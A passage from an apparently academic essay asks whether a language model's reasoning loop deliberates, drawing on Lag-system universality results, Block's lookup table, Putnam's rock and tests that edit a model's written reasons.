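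A chain can also split. In the resampling experiments by Bogdan and colleagues, copies of one chain could end with different answers. The question of which copy is the original matters less for a process than it would for a person, because the copies share the deliberation before the split and each then continues to its own ending.

The two main views differ most clearly over the edited text. On the network view, the user misled a thinker by changing its notes, while on the loop view, the user changed the thinker's working memory, which is closer to planting a false memory in someone. The user's share of the deliberating depends on the size of the edit. With one false sentence, the loop still proposed and rejected the other first steps. If the user had written the whole comparison and its conclusion, and the model had only copied the last line, the user would have done the deliberating.

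## Whether the view makes deliberation too easy to attribute

A model that copies the last line of a user's argument runs through the same loop as one that works the argument out, so the loop alone can't make something a deliberator. Critics can extend this objection to simpler devices. A shop till also reads a record, responds to it by a fixed rule and adds a line, yet nobody thinks it deliberates. If a growing record is enough to turn a simple responder into a deliberator, almost any looped device might qualify. The worry here is that the view would count far too many systems as deliberators, which is different from cognitive bloat, the problem of including too much in a single deliberating system.

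The loop view can exclude the till, because nothing in the till represents two possible courses of action and compares them. But part of the case for the loop was that repetition lets a network solve problems that no single pass can. If that is a reason to credit a loop with deliberation, it should apply to every loop that gains power in the same way, including some extremely simple ones.

### A computer made of short rules

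*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) compares a language model's loop to a *Lag system*, a kind of computer that the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step, it finds the rule that matches the first few symbols (two, in this paper), adds that rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol.

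The system has no other memory, but it can still keep track of a place in the string. Suppose the string is A B C* D, where the star marks the place. If neither of the first two symbols has a star, the system copies the first symbol to the end. If only the second has a star, it copies the first symbol and adds a star to the copy. If only the first has a star, it copies that symbol without the star.

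| Step | First two symbols | Added to the end | String afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B | A | B C* D A |
| 2 | B C* | B* | C* D A B* |
| 3 | C* D | C | D A B* C |

After three steps the star has moved one place to the left, from C to B. Moving it to the right is much harder because each step rewrites a symbol based on the symbol to its right. Information therefore travels only leftwards, and a signal has to go all the way round the string to reach a right-hand neighbour.

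With both movements, the system can imitate a Turing machine. Each symbol records what is on one square of the tape, whether the control unit is there and in what state, and a marker such as the star. In a string of *n* symbols, one step of the Turing machine takes 2*n* steps of the Lag system if the machine moves left, and usually *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n* if it moves right. For ten symbols, a left move takes 20 steps and a right move usually takes 840.

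When the Turing machine reaches the end of its tape, a special rule adds two symbols instead of one, which creates a new blank square. Only rules like this make the string longer, and Schuurmans and colleagues prove that the system needs them to be *universal*, meaning able to run any program written into the starting string. Their universal system has 2,027 rules, which they obtained from a very small Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols.

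Each rule involves at most four symbols, two that it reads and two that it writes. A table of four-symbol patterns is therefore enough to run any program. Such tables are among the simplest language models, and few people would say that they think.

Unlike a chatbot, which reads the most recent text, the Lag system reads from the front of the string and writes at the back, so it eventually rereads everything it has written. Schuurmans and colleagues call this arrangement *generalized* decoding, or *extended* decoding if a step can also add more than one symbol. The table needs both features to run every program. Their 262 symbols form only 262² = 68,644 pairs, so a table that responded to just the last two symbols would start repeating itself within that many steps, however long its record grew. A growing record adds little unless the responder can access its earlier contents, as an ordinary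 language model can through attention. But anyone can change the order in which a table reads its string, so this difference narrows the objection without removing it.

### A random network with a learned code

In their later paper, Lewandowski and colleagues use a shorter universal list of 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. They show that small networks with random weights can carry out these rules, given a suitable encoding of the symbols.

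The random network takes in two vectors and produces another. To use it as a Lag system, the researchers had to assign a vector to each of the 249 symbols. With an arbitrary assignment, the output for a pair of symbols would usually be closest to the vector for the wrong symbol. So they trained an encoder network to choose the vectors and a decoder network to turn them back into symbols, while keeping the random network's weights frozen. Training succeeded when the random network's output, rounded to the nearest assigned vector, was right for all 1,857 rules.

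The rest follows by induction, because if the coded string is correct before a step, the network adds the correct symbols and the string stays correct. Checking a finite list of rules therefore shows that the loop will run any program correctly for as long as it continues. The researchers tried 30 random initialisations of three kinds of network, one of which used attention. With vectors of 64 numbers, every run found a working code within 20,000 rounds of training, and some needed only about 1,000.

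Much of the result is due to the code. The 249 vectors contain 249 × 64 = 15,936 numbers, more than eight for every rule. Training fits these numbers to the rules, which is how information about the universal system gets into the loop. The random network contributes a fixed way of combining two vectors, and it has to be complicated enough for a suitable code to exist. The search failed when the network was below a certain size, which differed between the three kinds of network.

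During a run, the loop also needs the code to round each output to a symbol. The learned part is therefore in the alphabet and the sampler, while the network is untrained. It would be more accurate to describe the universal computer as a random network with a learned code than as a random network alone.

The same paper shows that a trained model, Meta's Llama 4, can apply all 1,857 rules when given a long prompt that contains the whole list. An automated search found a wording that worked. This is a demanding test of accurate lookup, but weak evidence about how the model handles an ordinary question.

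### Power without deliberation

A universal system can run a program that compares routes to the airport or one that counts to a thousand. Its computing power is the same in both cases, but only the first program compares alternatives, so the power gained by looping is not sufficient for deliberation. The theorems about written steps give the loop view more limited support. They show that a loop can make comparisons too long for a single pass, but whether it is making one depends on what happens in the particular run.

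Lewandowski and colleagues go further, arguing that if any computer can reason, a universal system can too. They conclude that when language models fail at logic or planning, the cause is the prompt and not an inherent limit on what the models can compute. In their view, training mainly improves *programmability*, the ease of finding a prompt that produces the desired behaviour.

This is right about what the systems could do with the right program, but a laptop without a chess program doesn't play chess. If training leads a model to write out and weigh alternatives when someone asks an ordinary question, it does more than make an existing deliberator convenient to use. Schuurmans and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that training does not teach a model to "reason or compute", because a random network is almost certainly a universal computer already. The later experiments support the claim about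 computing, provided the network has a code, but they did not test reasoning.

The objection is harder to answer when someone does run a program that compares plans on the pattern table. The string then contains the options, the table's rules develop them, and the comparison determines the result. The loop view implies that the table and the string together deliberate, and its proponents should accept this consequence. This doesn't make deliberation too easy to attribute, because the attribution depends on the string containing an entire planning program. The case also supports looking at the whole system, since the table contains the same rules whether it is used to compare routes or to count.

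### Rocks and recorded inputs

Philosophers faced a more extreme version of this problem long before large language models. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) examines Hilary Putnam's argument that every ordinary object runs every program of a simple kind. A rock's exact physical state never repeats between 12:00 and 12:07, so we can call its states in successive minutes s₁ to s₇. If "A" stands for s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇ and "B" for the others, the rock goes through ABABABA, just like a machine that alternates between states A and B. John Searle similarly claimed that his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar. If deliberation takes only a suitable labelling, a rock can deliberate, and the loop view is empty.

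Chalmers replies that running a program also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. In slightly different conditions the rock would have gone through other states, and Putnam's labelling gives no reason to expect those states to follow the program. It also omits any instructions that were not executed during the seven minutes.

Another fault of Putnam's labels is that only someone who already knows what the computation was can assign them. Petroncini, in *Caio Petroncini's Shortform*, points out that an engineer can specify which voltages in a chip represent which bits before running any program. A forum post, *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, observes that one could equally match the steps of a program to the integers, which only lists them. By contrast, training fixes the random network's code before any run begins, and the same 249 vectors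 work for every input, so under that code the network does carry out the rules.

Chalmers also describes a problem closer to language models. Suppose one device outputs 0 whatever number it receives, but keeps a list of its inputs, while another program tests whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 anyway. Every series of inputs leaves a different list, so one can label each list with the state that the prime-testing program would have reached. If the device also has a dial with enough settings to cover any leftover states, it meets all the requirements about what would happen in other circumstances without testing anything. A model's context is also a record of its inputs, so a critic could say that merely storing a prompt counts as carrying out any deliberation that would lead to the same answer.

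To exclude such cases, Chalmers requires the system's state to have separate parts that interact in the right way. If the prime-testing program stores a number in one place and a possible divisor in another, the device needs a separate part for each, and changing only one part must have the right effect. A device could meet this requirement artificially by copying its whole state into every part at every step. With three parts, it would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers accepts that such devices are logically possible and suggests adding a condition to rule them out, perhaps that a uniform mechanism lies behind all the steps.

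Written deliberation can meet the requirement about parts. In the puzzle about 24, one sentence might reject 13 + 10 and another propose 10 − 4. An experimenter can change either sentence and leave the other alone. If later passes compare the two options, each change should have its own appropriate effect, which would not happen with a passive list of inputs.

Some philosophers doubt that unrealised possibilities should matter. Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that any open system goes through the same series of states as a given program working on a given input, at least over a limited time. Bishop concludes that no functional account can explain feelings or visual experiences. This argument has some force, because it is hard to see how a connection that a system never uses could affect what it feels at the time. But the loop view attributes deliberation, not feelings,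 and deliberation more plausibly depends on unrealised possibilities. If we say that someone took the train because it was cheaper, we suggest that a higher fare might have changed their mind.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that responds sensibly in every circumstance without any intelligence of its own. A huge team of programmers goes through every conversation that people could type in an hour and stores the ones in which one side's contributions are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person replies, the machine searches for conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

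By one rough estimate, the machine would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it displays is that of its programmers.

This is a serious test case for the loop view, because the machine has a fixed responder, a random picker and a growing record. If the programmers also stored chains of thought, the machine would write out a false start on the puzzle about 24, object to it and reach the answer. If someone edited the false start halfway through, the machine would switch to a stored conversation in which the programmers had already worked out a suitable response. So it would pass even a test that changes its written reasons.

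Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. The moves are brilliant, but the player didn't work them out. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal process. This is hard to reconcile with the example, which assumes that the programmers have supplied a sensible response to everything anyone could type within the hour.

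On the working definition, Block's machine does not deliberate because the options were compared before the run began. During the run, it uses the whole record as a key to find the next line and never relates one option to another. Its entries are also independent, so a subtraction error in one stored conversation would spoil only that conversation, whereas a fault in a mechanism that works out subtractions would affect many problems. Chalmers's suggestion of a uniform mechanism would exclude the machine for the same reason.

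The pattern table is much smaller than Block's machine, but it has a better claim to deliberate when it runs a planning program, because it has no stored answers and has to work out each comparison. Block might disagree, since he also imagines a machine that predicts someone's behaviour by calculating the path of every particle in their body, and thinks it would only mimic that person's philosophising. But in the puzzle about 24, the string would contain actual numbers and actual attempts to combine them. A simulated sum is still a sum, and a simulated comparison of two sums seems to be a comparison too.

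Language models can't be lookup tables like Block's. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, while a network with a trillion weights has only 10¹² numbers to store its responses in, so it has to use the same weights for many different texts. But if its training data included a solution to this very puzzle, complete with a false start, the model might simply echo it, in which case whoever wrote the solution did the deliberating.

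### Stricter conditions

The most important safeguard against attributing deliberation too easily is the working definition's requirement that a system represent alternatives and compare them in the actual run. This excludes the till, Putnam's rock, Block's machine and a pattern table counting to a thousand. But the requirement is hard to check, because text can look like a comparison without working as one, and a network can compare options it never writes down.

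Researchers can test whether a model's written reason is a real one by changing it and looking at how the outcome changes, not just whether it does. Suppose a model recommends the train because it is cheaper than the bus. Doubling the train fare should count against the train, but doubling the bus fare should not. Replacing the sentence with nonsense might also change the recommendation, but only by confusing the model. Lanham and colleagues planted a mistake in a percentage calculation, which was a better test because the model went on to calculate the result that the wrong number implied. Changing even a real reason won't always change the final choice. If the train is also much faster, a higher fare may only make the decision closer.

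A single success could be luck or memory, so the same pattern should hold over many problems. Changing the numbers in the puzzle about 24 would make it harder to repeat a stored solution. In October 2026, as Fortnow reported, an AI system proved the unique games conjecture. Nobody had proved it before, so the system cannot have been repeating a stored proof. But breadth is better as evidence of deliberation than as part of its definition, since someone who can weigh only chess moves still deliberates about chess.

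Requiring that training or selection shaped the system to work this way is less convincing. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as a trained reasoning model, both networks would write the same text and respond the same way to every edit, so it would be strange to say that only one of them took part in deliberation. A history of selection can help explain what a system is supposed to do, and therefore what counts as a malfunction, but this is more useful for judging how well the system deliberates than whether it deliberates at all.

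History also matters in Block's example because it shows who made the comparison. Block does not deny that people could build a machine with intelligence of its own, but he expects they would do so by giving it ways to learn and solve problems, not by storing its replies.

Deliberation could also be a matter of degree. Systems differ in how many options they hold, how far ahead they follow each one, and how well the outcome reflects the reasons. People already talk this way when they say that someone hardly thought about a decision or considered it carefully. Degrees alone don't answer the objection, because a critic can reply that, on this view, tills deliberate slightly. The scale also needs a zero, and a system that never represents or compares alternatives belongs there.

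The table applies these conditions to the main examples. The training column shows whether anyone trained, selected or designed the system to compare options.

| System | Compares alternatives in the run | Suitable response to a changed reason | Holds over many problems | Trained or selected for it | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern table | Only if its program does | Depends on the program | Depends on the program | No, unless someone designed the program for it | From none upwards |
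| Random network with a learned code | Only if its program does | Depends on the program | Depends on the program | No, training fitted only the code to the rules | Same as the pattern table |
| Block's lookup table | No | Yes | Yes, within the hour | Programmers designed it to imitate this | None |
| Model writing filler | Perhaps inside the network | No written reasons to change | Not known | Usually not | None in the text, unclear inside |
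| Reasoning model | Sometimes | In some tests | On some kinds of problem | Partly, since training rewards correct answers | Varies widely |
| Person with paper | Often | Usually, though people also rationalise | Yes | Plausibly, through evolution and education | Varies, often high |

The pattern table and the random network get nearly the same entries because they carry out the same kind of rules. The reasoning model's entries have to be judged separately for each chain of thought, because a model might weigh three methods for one problem and then write a paragraph that has no effect on its answer to the next.

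### Whether the network is the real deliberator after all

If a loop is easy to have and these conditions determine which loops deliberate, a defender of the network view can argue that whatever meets the conditions is the real deliberator. The conditions about changed reasons and many problems give this argument some support, because a model's weights largely determine how it would respond to an edit and are what its work on different problems has in common.

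The universal systems show that this is not true of every loop. When a pattern table runs a planning program, the sensitivity to reasons comes from the program in the string, and the table's rules would be the same if the program only counted. A prompt can have a similar role in a language model, as it did when Llama 4 read the 1,857 rules from its context. The ability therefore need not come from the component that stays the same across problems, or from the weights.

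Training does not identify the network as the deliberator either. Training a reasoning model shapes its weights, but Lewandowski and colleagues trained only a set of 249 vectors, the code that goes with their random network. If the trained part were always the deliberator, those vectors would be the deliberator whenever the system ran a planning program, which is absurd.

In Searle's Chinese room, a person manipulates Chinese symbols by following instructions that implement a computer program. Chalmers holds that the marks on paper form a causal system distinct from the one in the person's head. Suppose someone carried out by hand the 1,857 rules of a program that compares routes to the airport. They would be thinking about which symbols match, and might not know that the program concerned travel. A person who writes down two routes and weighs them is thinking about the routes themselves,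 even though both people use a pencil and a growing record.

The requirement that a comparison take place in the actual run can support attributing deliberation to the network only when the comparison happens inside the network, as it may in some models that write filler. If the options are in the text and later passes compare them, it supports attributing deliberation to the loop.

### The sceptical view

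Højer would object to attributing deliberation to even the best reasoning model. In the definitions Højer surveys, reasoning means thinking logically and systematically, but researchers now apply the word to models because of the format of their output. Training rewards a model for matching the probabilities of text, and that objective does not enforce logic.

Højer proposes two ways to measure how far a model departs from logic. Let $\kappa(\cdot \mid x)$ be the model's probabilities for the next token after a text $x$, and let $t(x)$ be a version of the text with the same logical content. The first measure asks for the smallest $\varepsilon$ such that

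$$V\big(\kappa(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \varepsilon$$

for all such changes. Here $V$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The other measure concerns rules of inference. If $y$ follows from $x$ by a rule, the model should give $y$ a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, with $\delta$ as small as possible. A model that reads "If it rains, the match is off" and "It is raining" should almost always conclude that the match is off. Højer cites studies in which models fail such tests of consistency, for example when irrelevant details of a problem change.

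These failures matter, but they don't show that reasoning is absent. Højer takes the ideal of invariance from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who showed that people violate it. For example, people choose differently between medical programmes depending on whether the same outcomes are described as lives saved or lives lost. They are reasoning badly in such cases, but few would conclude that people don't reason.

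Højer's first measure is also taken at the wrong stage. Suppose one wording of a problem leads a model to begin with "First" 90% of the time and "Let" 10% of the time, and another wording reverses these figures. The distance between the two distributions is 0.8, which looks like a serious inconsistency even if the model always reaches the same answer. A fairer test would compare the answers after complete runs, which means treating consistency as a property of the loop.

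The main argument, that a language model is a Markov kernel, is too general to support the sceptical conclusion. The universal list of 1,857 rules is also a fixed mapping from a short context to the next symbols, yet with a suitable program in the string it can check proofs without making a logical mistake. A system can therefore be a Markov kernel and still follow logic, though being universal isn't enough to make it deliberate.

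Højer accepts that a chain of thought improves performance and makes a model strictly more expressive, but attributes the benefit to more accurate statistical inference over the training distribution. As evidence, Højer cites a finding by Stechly and colleagues that even semantically invalid chains can help on certain tasks. The swapped maze records are an example. But in the resampling experiments, the plans and doubts that a model wrote did affect its answer. Both kinds of run can be called "inference", as long as the word doesn't hide this difference.
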